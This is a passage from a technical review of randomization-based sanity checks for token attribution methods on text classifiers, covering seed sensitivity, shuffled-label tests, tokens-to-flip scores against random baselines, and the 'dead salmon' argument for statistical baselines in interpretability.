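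The published p-values for BERT are consistent with a single correlation pooled over about nine pairs of models. If the correlation was pooled this way, a method could score well just by distinguishing trained models from random ones. If half the pairs were far apart in both activations and attributions, half were close in both, and the two distances were unrelated within each half, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.75. All the BERT values are below that, so they are little evidence that the methods cleanly separate trained from random models, at least by this measure.

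The correlation can also arise when the attributions have no connection to the model. Random attributions scored about zero in eight of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset, but 0.43 for the convolutional network on film reviews, perhaps because both distances depended on the length of the review. The gradient norm's 0.58 in that combination is therefore much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero.

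### More seeds, more tasks

Wu and Ong found much more stable attributions. They fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two models' token scores.

| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Attention tracing | 0.73 | 0.85 |

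All four methods were more stable on the two short-text datasets than on the two long-review datasets. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness. Attention tracing had a stability score of 0.85, even though it did little better than chance in the word-deletion test.

Wu and Ong also compared the scores of shared words across models trained on different datasets, and found strong correlations for every method. They suggest that BERT's learned weights generalize across similar tasks. The pretrained encoder may instead give certain words high scores whatever the fine-tuning. Testing models with random heads would have been especially useful here, because they would show much the same pattern if the second explanation were right.

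Attributions can differ far more when many more seeds are compared. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. The seed set the starting weights of the head, the order of the training texts and the units that dropout switched off. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The 100 most accurate models all reached at least 95.4%, and the best and worst of them did not differ significantly in accuracy on the 1,000 test articles.

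Two classifiers that are each 96% accurate could disagree on up to 8% of texts, so Bogaert and colleagues compared attributions only on texts where the models gave the same prediction. They computed attributions with relevance propagation and correlated those from one half of the models with those from the other half. For the 100 most accurate models, the correlation was 0.15 on one text and 0.42 on another.

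In one example, three models trained with different seeds all correctly classified a news item about a parliamentary motion, but their attributions highlighted different tokens. Attributions for two of the seeds emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while those for the third gave the most weight to political nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union".

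The correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 are far below the 0.79 to 0.89 that Wu and Ong found for relevance propagation, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. Wu and Ong discarded the attributions' signs and used whole test sets, whereas Bogaert and colleagues used a different version of the method and measured correlations on only two short texts. The encoder may also matter, since CamemBERT has RoBERTa's architecture and RoBERTa had the lowest overlaps between seeds in Zafar and colleagues' experiments.

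The 2026 follow-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tests what makes attributions stable. Its simplest task uses ten-word sentences whose class depends only on whether they contain "John" or "James". The attributions for a hundred models with perfect accuracy were almost identical and put nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the attributions slightly less stable.

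Replacing "James" with a random word had a larger effect. The second class then had no marker of its own, so a model could recognise it only by the absence of "John". Token attributions can't highlight a missing word, and stability for this class fell to about 0.7. Stability differed even more between real tasks. Attributions were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics, where models reached 99.8% accuracy, than for the news and opinion articles, where they reached about 96%.

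That 0.7 is not comparable with the correlations above, because it measures how well each attribution correlates with the mean of the others. Averaging removes noise. If $m$ attributions have equal variance and every pair correlates at $r$, the correlation of one with the mean of the rest is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1} + \frac{m-2}{m-1}\,r}} ,$$

which approaches $\sqrt{r}$ when $m$ is large. A value of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5. With 100 models, the earlier correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 would become 0.38 and 0.64.

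In the experiment with names, attributions from different seeds agree when only one word decides the label, which supports Zafar and colleagues' suggestion that redundant words are one cause of the variation. Because the amount of variation differs across tasks, someone running a randomization test can't use a reference value from another paper. They have to measure it with a second model trained on the same dataset with the same encoder, using the same attribution method.

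### Whole sentences instead of tokens

In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues also ran the different-initializations test on sentences, with KernelSHAP removing whole sentences. For BERT on IMDB, two trained models had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of reviews, but never exactly the same top quarter of tokens. With a random head, the top quarters did not overlap at all in 49% of reviews for sentences and 8% for tokens.

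Unrelated rankings of so few sentences often have no top sentence in common. With eight sentences and a top two, the chance is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}}{\binom{8}{2}} = \frac{15}{28} \approx 54\% .$$

IMDB reviews in this study average ten sentences. Two random selections from ten sentences have none in common 62% of the time if each contains two sentences, and 29% of the time if each contains three, so the observed 49% is roughly chance level. That is a good result for KernelSHAP, but it doesn't show that attribution to sentences detects a random head better than attribution to tokens.

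The agreement between seeds is stronger evidence. Two unrelated rankings of eight sentences have the same top pair only 1 time in 28 (3.6%), so 53% agreement is far above chance. The comparison with tokens is still unfair, because two models need to agree on only two or three sentences, but on more than fifty tokens in an average review.

Part of the improvement comes from reduced sampling noise. Ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, fewer than the 2,068 altered versions that KernelSHAP was allowed, so the method had little to estimate. When Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on the same trained model, the overlap between runs was 12 to 67 points higher for sentences than for tokens.

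Noise does not fully explain why sentence scores agree better than token scores between seeds. Adding up token scores to get sentence scores mostly did not make repeated runs more consistent, but the sentence scores still agreed better between seeds in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, as many as when KernelSHAP removed whole sentences. Sentence scores also agreed better in most combinations for Integrated Gradients, which involves no sampling.

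When KernelSHAP removed whole sentences instead of tokens, the overlap between seeds rose on short documents and fell on long ones. It was 5 to 22 points higher on IMDB and a set of medical abstracts, which averaged eight sentences, and 4 to 25 points lower on Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117.

These differences are medians, which can be fragile when the overlap has few possible values. When only the top two tokens are compared, the overlap can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. On IMDB, slightly more than half of the reviews had an overlap of 1 for BERT. If the share had been slightly less than half, the median could have fallen to 1/3.

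### Different attributions can both be correct

The name "different-initializations test" suggests that a method fails if two trained models receive different attributions. Zafar and colleagues base this criterion on implementation invariance, a principle introduced with Integrated Gradients. It requires identical attributions for functionally equivalent models, which return the same output for every possible input. Agreement on 98% of test predictions is a much weaker condition because it covers only the predicted classes for texts in the test set, not the scores behind them.

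Suppose every favourable review in a dataset contains both "superb" and "moving", and no unfavourable review contains either. One classifier uses only "superb" and another uses only "moving". They agree on every review in the dataset, but leave-one-out gives all the credit to "superb" for the first classifier and to "moving" for the second. Both attributions are correct, and the classifiers would disagree on a review that contained only one of the words.

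Zafar and colleagues' results fit this possibility. Pairs of RoBERTa models agreed on 95.5% of predictions on average, slightly more than pairs of DistilBERT models (93.8%). But their average token overlap under the gradient was only 0.56, compared with 0.77 for DistilBERT. Agreement on predictions therefore did not reliably indicate agreement on attributions. Either the RoBERTa models computed their predictions in more varied ways, or the gradient was noisier for them.

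Exact Shapley values allow a tester to draw a firmer conclusion. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between two models' scores over all the altered versions of a text. Adding token $i$ to an altered version changes each model's score by some amount, and these two amounts can differ by at most $2\delta$. A Shapley value is an average of such changes, so

$$|\phi_i^{A} - \phi_i^{B}| \le 2\delta .$$

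If "superb" has a Shapley value of 0.5 in one model and 0.1 in another, the two models' scores must differ by at least 0.2 on some altered version of the sentence. The different attributions then reflect a real difference between the models, though perhaps only on altered sentences that nobody would write. For KernelSHAP's estimates, the 0.2 bound holds only up to sampling error.

Gradients have no such bound. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.01, but can change its gradient by 10. Two models could therefore behave almost identically near a text and still have very different gradients. A tester can check for this by running both models on the same set of altered texts. If their scores also diverge, the different attributions may be correct. If the scores stay close, the gradients reflect small local irregularities that hardly affect either model's output.

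## Training on shuffled labels

A classifier with random weights can differ from a trained one in ways that have little to do with the task, such as the scale of its weights. The label randomization test avoids this problem by comparing two fully trained classifiers, one trained on the original labels and the other on shuffled labels. Both fit their training data, so a change in the attributions is easier to trace to the lost relation between texts and classes.

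### Checking that the model has memorized

The procedure of Adebayo and colleagues applies unchanged to text. The tester permutes the labels, trains a model to above 95% accuracy on them, checks that its accuracy on held-out texts is no better than guessing, and compares its attributions for those texts with those of the model trained on the true labels. The tester needs both accuracy checks. A model that has not fitted the shuffled labels may give almost the same output for every text, which makes it little better than an untrained one. But a good fit doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the true pattern. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some of which had wrong answers. By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly. An incomplete shuffle could leave a text classifier in the same state, and only the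 held-out accuracy would show this.

On the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. An accuracy of 40% would be as bad a sign as 60%, because the model would still be separating the classes, but with the labels swapped.

With two classes of equal size, every shuffle is as likely as the one that reverses all of its labels. Training on the reversed labels, from a head whose starting weights also have reversed signs, produces exactly the opposite logit. The expected signed correlation with the original attributions is therefore zero, as with random output layers, and the average absolute correlation is again more informative.

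### One published comparison on text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues report the test on their BERT sentiment classifier in an appendix. They show Integrated Gradients highlights for the original model and for one trained on shuffled SST-2 labels, and write that the two sets of highlights "look pretty different". They compare them visually and report no similarity score.

The paper also doesn't give the training or test accuracy of the shuffled-label model. The original model was fine-tuned with a library's default settings, which normally means three passes over the data. If the shuffled-label model was trained the same way, it may never have memorized its labels, and the highlights could differ because it had learned very little.

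Max-sensitivity, which had barely responded to random weights, hardly changed after the shuffle either, and nor did the departure from completeness.

Four searches of preprints found no other label randomization test on text. The searches did not cover the wider web or medical databases, so another may exist, but the test is rare. For example, *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* describes its sanity test as parameter randomization alone.

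Researchers have measured the effect in other fields. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022) used mutual information to compare attributions before and after shuffling, for models that infer mental states from brain scans. *Time to Focus* (2022) made the same comparison for time series models, using correlations. The correlations for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, GradientSHAP and Guided Backpropagation were about three times as large as those for KernelSHAP, the plain gradient and Dynamask, a method that learns which inputs to mask. Three of the four methods with higher correlations multiply by the input, which is consistent with the explanation for images. All the correlations were low, so *Time to Focus* concluded that the methods depend on the labels.

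### Shuffled labels with a planted clue

A related experiment goes further than the label randomization test because it establishes which words the model must use. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM classifier with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy on held-out reviews, so it must have used the articles, since nothing else predicted the labels.

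Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. In a variant, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. On average, these received 12.0% of the attention, and the uninformative articles in the first half received about 12.6%.

An LSTM's vector for a word also contains information about its neighbours, so some of the attention on words near the articles could reflect the articles themselves. But someone looking at the highlights would still not learn that the articles decided the class.

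Attention could easily pass an ordinary label randomization test on these reviews, because a model trained on the original labels would probably have quite different attention weights. The planted clue shows that the weights are uninformative even if attention passes. Bastings and colleagues' marker tokens serve the same purpose. Random relabelling also guarantees that no other word in the review can help the classifier.

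### What the encoder keeps from pretraining

Adebayo and colleagues trained their small image networks from random starting weights, so the shuffled-label models were never trained on a real relation between images and labels. But a BERT classifier starts with a pretrained encoder, and shuffling the fine-tuning labels doesn't erase what that encoder has learned about words.

Similar attributions from the two models could therefore come from pretraining. Sarpong and Commey write that an attribution is not sensitive to what the model has learned if it changes little when the model is trained on shuffled labels. This claim is too strong for a fine-tuned BERT, because most of what the model has learned came from pretraining, and the attribution may depend heavily on that.

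Fitting shuffled labels usually requires changing the encoder. A single linear layer on BERT's 768-entry output can typically fit random labels perfectly for only about 1,500 texts, but the smaller version of SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences. To get above 95% accuracy on the shuffled training labels, the tester has to fine-tune the encoder or add a much larger head. The label randomization test therefore differs from head-only randomization, in which every Jacobian $J_i$ stays the same.

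Training on shuffled labels probably changes most of the encoder's layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned BERT and three small GPT-style models on 12 text classification tasks in which 15% of the training labels were wrong. They tried to undo the memorization of these labels, for example by swapping in layers from models trained on the original labels with the same random seeds. Changing any single layer usually had little effect. For OPT, one of the GPT-style models, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to fully undo the memorization on SST-2 and a textual entailment task. A complete shuffle may affect the layers differently, but these results suggest that it would alter the norms of the gradients as well as their signs.

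Pretraining also makes random labels slow to learn. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to recognise names in news text after permuting up to half of the labels. BERT first learned the true pattern, then for several epochs kept giving the right answer for mislabelled words before it began to memorise the wrong labels. With 30% of the labels permuted, its validation score during this middle phase was only 0.9% lower than with none permuted. A BERT model without pretraining had no such phase.

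A partial shuffle or a short training run could produce a model that has learned the task almost normally. If its attributions resembled those of the original model, a tester might wrongly blame the attribution method. A complete shuffle leaves no true pattern to learn first, but memorizing the shuffled labels may still take many more epochs than ordinary fine-tuning.

Training both models from random starting weights would remove the effect of pretraining. This seems feasible, since *NoiseBench* (2024) found that DistilBERT starts to fit wrong labels in a name-recognition task even without pretraining. But the result would describe a less accurate kind of classifier than the one people use. Running the test both with and without pretraining would show how much of any remaining similarity comes from the pretrained encoder.

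### Memorizing with rare words

After the labels are shuffled, common words are almost useless for predicting them, but rare words can still be predictive. If a word occurs in $k$ training texts and the two classes are the same size, the chance that all $k$ texts get the same label is about $2^{1-k}$, which is 50% for two texts and 6% for five. If a word occurs in 200 texts, typically between 46% and 54% of them will be in the favourable class. A common word like "superb" therefore hardly helps a model fit the shuffled labels, but an actor's name that occurs only once is enough to identify its review.

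This suggests that a shuffled-label model relies on rare words, though it could also use unusual combinations of common ones. Evidence from models trained on true labels is mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) measured how strongly each training text influenced DistilBERT's prediction for that same text, and divided this influence among the text's tokens. On SST-2, the most memorized tokens tended to be opinion words that contradicted the label, such as "tremendous promise" in an unfavourable review. In a dataset of sentence pairs, however, some of the most memorized examples depended on rare pairs of words, such as "keyboard" and "piano", which occurred together only twice in the training data.

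The opinion words probably stood out because the model had learned from other reviews that they usually appear with the opposite label. Shuffling all the labels removes that pattern, so rare words seem more likely to matter in this test.

In either case, the shuffled-label model has to fit its data very differently from the original. Almost any method that responds to the model should then produce very different attributions, even if it describes neither model well. A large change is the minimum to expect, so it is little evidence of which method is better.

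### Which texts to compare

Attributions may change by different amounts on training texts and held-out texts. The shuffled-label model can use whatever it memorized about a training text, but a new text may lack the memorized words, and the model's output for it depends on accidental resemblances to the training data. A faithful attribution might therefore concentrate on one name in a training text but spread over many words in a new one. Adebayo and colleagues used test inputs, which are the natural choice for classifiers that will process new texts. Comparing the results with those on training texts would help interpret them.

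The most useful training texts are those that kept their labels after the shuffle, about half of them when there are two equal classes. The model trained on true labels and the model trained on shuffled labels should predict the same class for these texts, usually with high confidence, but for different reasons. A change in the attributions then can't come from a change in the prediction. For held-out texts, the two models will agree only about half the time, so the tester should compute attributions for the same class in both.

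The tester needs a second model trained on a new shuffle, as well as the second true-label model described in the previous section. Suppose the original attributions overlap by 0.4 with those from the first shuffle. If the attributions from the two shuffles also overlap by 0.4, the similarity probably comes from something all the models share, such as the pretrained encoder or the text itself. If they overlap by 0.6, it could mean that both shuffled-label models rely on the same rare words and that the method detects this.

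Word position can also make attributions similar. In the ten-word sentences of *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, the average attributions for the class without a marker word seemed to favour words at the beginning and end of the sentence. Two models trained on shuffled labels might share this pattern even if they learned nothing in common about the words. Dankers and Titov used the same seeds for all their models, which prevents further differences due to the starting head and the order of the training texts.

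### Permuting prompts and answers

A model trained on next-token prediction has no labels separate from its text. Each token is both a target and part of the input for later tokens, so shuffling the tokens also scrambles the inputs. A tester could shuffle only the targets, but the model would then have to memorize each one separately. With 7 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, that is about 140 targets per weight. The model would more likely learn only how common each token is and make the same prediction after every prompt. Its attributions would then be close to zero, and the tester would learn no more than from a comparison with a freshly initialized model.

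The label randomization test works on a pretrained generative model if the tester fine-tunes the model as a classifier. Dankers and Titov's GPT-style models reached near-perfect training accuracy with 15% of the labels wrong, even though each model had only 125 to 160 million weights.

For free-form answers, the closest substitute is to fine-tune one copy of the model on correct prompt-answer pairs and another on the same prompts with the answers permuted. The tester would compare the two copies' attributions for the same fixed answer. It is best to explain only the first token of that answer, because permuting the answers doesn't break the links between tokens within an answer. For example, "York" is likely to follow "New" whatever the prompt was.

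The model may also have learned the correct answers before fine-tuning, and memorizing wrong ones may not erase them. The tester could avoid this by inventing a rule for the experiment, such as making the correct answer depend only on whether the second word of the prompt is a colour. The copy trained on correct pairs could learn the rule and apply it to new prompts, while the other copy could only memorize its shuffled answers. The tester would also know which word the first copy's attributions should highlight.

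## Untrained models as a baseline for faithfulness scores

The tests so far compare a random model's attributions with the trained model's. A random model can also serve as a baseline for a quality score. The tester measures how well each set of attributions explains its own model and checks whether the trained model's score is better. The same method can pass the first kind of test and appear to fail the second. For example, a perfect method would pass the first because it would give very different attributions for two very different models, but it would appear to fail the second because it would explain both models equally well.

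### Tokens-to-flip with trained and random heads

Zafar and colleagues used a random model in this second way too. Their score is the tokens-to-flip percentage, which they call infidelity. They replace a text's tokens with the model's unknown-word token, starting with the highest attribution, and record what share they have replaced when the predicted class changes. A low percentage is good, because it means that the ranking starts with the tokens that hold the prediction in place. For comparison, they also ranked tokens by random numbers. They did this for their trained classifiers and for the copies with random classification heads, which they call untrained. The results for BERT were:

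| Ranking | SST-2, trained | SST-2, random head | IMDB, trained | IMDB, random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 22% | 26% | 10% | 9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 38% | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| SmoothGrad | 46% | 41% | 45% | 36% |
| Gradient | 50% | 42% | 46% | 35% |
| Random numbers | 61% | 49% | 58% | 42% |

In an SST-2 sentence of average length, 22% is about four words and 61% is about twelve. With a random head, KernelSHAP still needed about half as many replacements as random numbers did. On IMDB it needed less than a quarter as many, and its percentage was slightly lower than on the trained model.

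The percentages for trained models and models with random heads are not directly comparable, because the predictions of models with random heads are easier to flip. Excluding RoBERTa on IMDB, flipping a trained model's prediction using random numbers required replacing 63% of tokens on average, compared with 43% for a model with a random head. A random head probably leaves more texts close to the boundary between classes.

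On the random-head models, KernelSHAP beat random numbers by 9 to 33 points in all 15 of these combinations of encoder and dataset. The gradient methods usually beat random numbers too, but Integrated Gradients did worse for BERT on IMDB, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did very slightly worse for BERT on financial headlines.

For RoBERTa on IMDB, 99 or 100% of the tokens had to be replaced under every ranking, including the random one. If this random head always predicts the same class, as Zafar and colleagues suspect, no replacement can change the prediction. The RoBERTa copy's accuracy of 51% fits that explanation, because IMDB has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews and a constant prediction would be right about half the time. The paper's text names the DistilBERT copy instead, but that copy was right only 20% of the time. The near-100% values therefore carry no information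 about the attribution methods and should be left out of any average.

A milder form of this problem may affect other combinations. A text may never flip if the model already assigns it the same class as a text made up entirely of unknown-word tokens. This could explain why even KernelSHAP had to replace 43 to 60% of the tokens in financial headlines on the trained models. The largest class in that dataset is 47 percentage points more common than the smallest, and a trained model probably predicts the largest class when words are missing.

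### Can a method fail by explaining a random model?

A network with random weights is still a function from texts to classes. Its prediction depends on only some of the words in a text, and a faithful method should find those words. Zafar and colleagues write that the methods "fail the untrained model test" because they beat random numbers on a model with a random head. Their conclusion requires that such a model contain nothing to explain.

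In the toy classifier with random weights $(-1, 1)$, "superb", "thin" and "plot" contribute −2, 2 and 0.5, for a total of 0.5, so the classifier classifies the text as favourable. Removing "thin" lowers the total to −1.5 and flips the prediction, whereas removing "superb" raises it to 2.5. An attribution that ranks "thin" first is therefore correct for this classifier, even though it is absurd for "thin" to support a favourable prediction.

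The same holds for any two-class model that adds up token contributions. No set of $k$ tokens has a larger total contribution than the top $k$, so removing tokens in order of their contributions flips the prediction in the fewest possible steps. This is true whether the contributions are learned or random. A perfect method would therefore fail Zafar and colleagues' criterion. A method could pass by measuring the model's accuracy first and returning random numbers if it was poor, but this would make the method worse.

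KernelSHAP came first or joint first in every combination, with both trained and random heads. In this experiment, it estimated each token's effect by replacing tokens with the unknown-word token, and the tokens-to-flip percentage uses the same replacement. This match made KernelSHAP especially likely to do well on both models and may partly explain its lead over the gradient methods.

Zafar and colleagues also conclude that evaluators should compute the score on untrained models before using it to judge methods. Their results support this better than they support the claim that the methods failed. A classifier head that learned nothing from its labels can still produce a good tokens-to-flip percentage, so a good percentage can't show that an attribution reveals what the classifier learned from them. This is a limitation of the score rather than the attributions.

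Even this conclusion applies only to the head, because the "untrained" models kept their encoders. As on SST-2, BERT with a random head still separated the IMDB classes to some extent (its accuracy was 27%, well below chance), so its attributions may have highlighted opinion words because the model relied on them. Measuring the score a model can get with no learning at all requires randomizing the encoder as well.

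*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, takes a view closer to that of Zafar and colleagues. It argues that saliency maps give plausible interpretations of models at initialization, which casts doubt on their use for understanding trained models. The objection is reasonable if "plausible" means convincing to people. Nothing in a fully random network favors opinion words, so a method that highlights them anyway is probably responding to something other than the network. But if the method highlights arbitrary words, and replacing them flips the prediction, it is working properly. The tokens-to-flip percentage measures this effect on the prediction, not how convincing the highlighted words are, so a good value on a random model is no cause for suspicion.

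### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally for such baselines. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which an analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

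The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher first specifies which questions an explanation should answer, what form it can take and how to measure its errors. One question might be what the model returns when "superb" is missing. If $q(M)$ is the model's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ implies, and $D$ measures the difference, the expected error is

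$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(q(M),\, S_e(q))\big].$$

When token scores are meant to add up to the model's output on altered versions of a text, the researcher reports the remaining error and its uncertainty, and tests the result against explicit alternatives. These include a fully random network, a network with a single block of layers randomized, randomly rotated activations, shuffled labels and a partly trained checkpoint. Another alternative, a network with trained embeddings but otherwise random weights, shows how much of the result was already present in the embeddings.

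For a formal test, the researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, and computes it for the trained model and for $B$ random ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. Zafar and colleagues used one random head per classifier, so the smallest possible p-value for any one classifier would be 0.5.

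The paper's own experiments use probes, simple models that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of pretrained BERT predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 BERT models with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random models. Probes were also used to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The token embeddings of Pythia-160m alone explained about 45% of the variance, which fell only to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones.

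A random network can therefore carry a good deal of information about a text, because the words contain it and random layers preserve much of it. The sentiment result is weaker evidence that BERT's pretraining adds nothing. The experiment used 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, so each probe had 900 training sentences for 768 activations. With so few examples, a linear probe without regularization could typically fit any labels perfectly. A larger sample might reveal a difference between the pretrained model and the random ones.

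None of these experiments tests token attributions, and the proposed p-value can mislead when applied to them. The paper suggests that $T$ could be the correlation between attribution scores and the actual effects of interventions. Suppose a method matches those effects perfectly in every model. Then $T$ is 1 for the trained model and for all the random ones, and

$$\hat p = \frac{1+B}{B+1} = 1 .$$

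The perfect method gets the worst possible p-value. The paper's test suits the claim that an attribution reveals something the model acquired in training, but not the claim that the attribution describes the model correctly. The paper itself warns against this kind of mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed.

A test of the claim about training should use a statistic $T$ that depends on something only training could supply. $T$ could be the share of planted marker tokens that a method ranks at the top, since a fully random model would not be expected to favor the markers. The tester would have to randomize the encoder too, because fine-tuning may have made it sensitive to the markers.

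The paper answers several possible objections to its proposal. One is that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics, but the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. Another is that explanations should be judged by their usefulness. The paper agrees, but notes that a usefulness benchmark without a baseline can also reward dead salmons.

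It also calls comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well. A text version of its worked example is a classifier that calls a review favourable if it contains "superb" or "moving". If a review contains both words, either one is enough to preserve the prediction. An explanation that names only "superb" therefore fits as well as one that names only "moving", and preferring short explanations doesn't help choose between them. Changing each word separately, with the other held fixed at different values, shows that the classifier uses both, which a comparison with a random baseline would not show.

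### Sparse autoencoders

The same question of interpretation arises for sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues found similar interpretability scores for features from trained and random transformers, but they acknowledge that the random networks still perform a basic computation, which the autoencoders might interpret faithfully. When they gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance, so the scores do depend on some real structure. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion, relays replies from other researchers who accepted the result but thought that the automated scoring partly explained it. The annotations to *Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 song about interpretability research, describe features found in random networks as "truly represented" but not generalizing in any meaningful way. In *Sanity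 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Such scores therefore give little evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, even when the model it analyses is fully trained.

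### Reporting a score against the baseline

A tokens-to-flip percentage is easier to interpret next to the percentage for random numbers on the same model. The saving, $1 - F_{\text{method}}/F_{\text{random}}$, is the share of replacements that the method avoids, where $F$ is the tokens-to-flip percentage. For BERT, the savings are:

| Dataset and method | Trained | Random head |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, KernelSHAP | 64% (22 against 61) | 47% (26 against 49) |
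| SST-2, Integrated Gradients | 38% (38 against 61) | 12% (43 against 49) |
| IMDB, KernelSHAP | 83% (10 against 58) | 79% (9 against 42) |
| IMDB, Integrated Gradients | 33% (39 against 58) | −17% (49 against 42) |

Subtracting the second column from the first does not isolate the part of the score that is due to training, because a method also gets a larger difference if it works badly on the random model. On IMDB, the difference is 4 points for KernelSHAP and 50 for Integrated Gradients, although KernelSHAP flipped the prediction much sooner on both models. A paper should therefore report the savings on both models and not rank methods by the difference.

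The baseline can still suggest when a method helps. Leaving out RoBERTa on IMDB again, Integrated Gradients needed 4 points fewer replacements than the plain gradient on the trained models, but 1 point more with random heads. Averaging gradients along a path may help mainly when the output has flattened near the input, which seems more likely for a confident trained classifier than for a random head. This is only a guess, and the results from the trained models alone would not have suggested it.

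The lowest achievable percentage is another useful reference, because it shows whether a low percentage comes from a good ranking or from a model that is easy to flip. A greedy search can approximate it by trying every remaining token at each step and replacing the one that moves the prediction furthest towards another class. This takes at most 190 runs of the model for a 19-token sentence and about 5,000 for a 227-token review that flips after 23 replacements. The search can miss a smaller set of tokens, but if KernelSHAP needs only slightly more replacements than the search, there is little room for a better ranking.

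Testing KernelSHAP with more random heads need not take much longer, because the method spends most of its time running the encoder on altered texts, and a new head doesn't change the encoder's output. The tester can store the output for each altered text and apply 20 heads to it. Only the replacements for the tokens-to-flip percentage need new encoder runs, because their order depends on the head. For each head, the tester should also report the share of texts whose prediction never flips, which would reveal a constant prediction like RoBERTa's.

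The tester can also keep the model and shuffle the explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this for explanations made of curves, each relating a feature's value to its effect. It shuffles the values along each curve, which preserves the sizes of the effects but destroys their connection to the feature, and measures how much worse the explanation then predicts the model's outputs. Shuffling a token ranking's scores among the tokens of a text gives a random order, so the random numbers of Zafar and colleagues already provide this comparison. If a ranking beats them, this shows that it contains information about the model it explains, whether or not that model was trained.

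## What a pass or a failure proves

The case for the randomization tests is a short argument:

1. An attribution that explains what a model learned must depend on what the model learned.
2. Randomizing the weights, or training on shuffled labels, removes what the model learned.
3. A certain method's attributions don't change when the tester does this.
4. Therefore, that method's attributions don't explain what the model learned.

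If the attributions change, the test shows only that they depend on something the tester altered, which is necessary but not sufficient for explaining the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Some researchers conclude more from a pass. For example, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* treats a complete change in the maps as a sign that a method depends on the model and makes no invalid assumptions, but only the first conclusion follows.

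### Passing with random numbers

A method can pass both randomization tests even if its scores contain no information about which words the model used. For example, a method could seed a random number generator with the model's weights and the text, then return one random number per token. Repeated runs on the same model and text would give identical scores, but changing a single weight would give unrelated scores.

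Two further checks would catch the generator. The first is to renumber the hidden units of a layer, which rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes. The generator's scores would change, violating the implementation invariance described earlier. The second is to compare two classifiers trained with different seeds. The generator's scores for them would be unrelated, no more similar than its scores for a trained model and a random one.

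A small modification lets the generator pass both checks. Its seed becomes the text plus the classes that the model predicts for ten easy reviews. Functionally equivalent models get the same scores because they predict the same classes. Nearly all well-trained classifiers also get the same scores as each other, because they classify all ten reviews correctly. A random head that assigned classes by coin flips would match those ten predictions only once in 1,024 draws. The modified generator's scores are therefore stable across training runs and change completely under randomization, but they are still random numbers.

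A more realistic method could also pass while highlighting the wrong words. For example, it could shift every score in the earlier attributions for "the film is not very good" one word to the right and move the last score to the first word. "Very" would then have the −0.90 that belonged to "not", and "the" would have the 0.70 that belonged to "good". If the method shifted the randomized model's scores in the same way, the Spearman correlation would still be −0.94, and the cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap wouldn't change either, because none of these measures depends on which word each pair of scores belongs to. Every method therefore gets the same test result as a version of it that shifts the scores to the wrong words.

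To tell the two versions apart, a tester has to change the text and check whether the model's output responds as the scores imply.

### Noise looks like sensitivity

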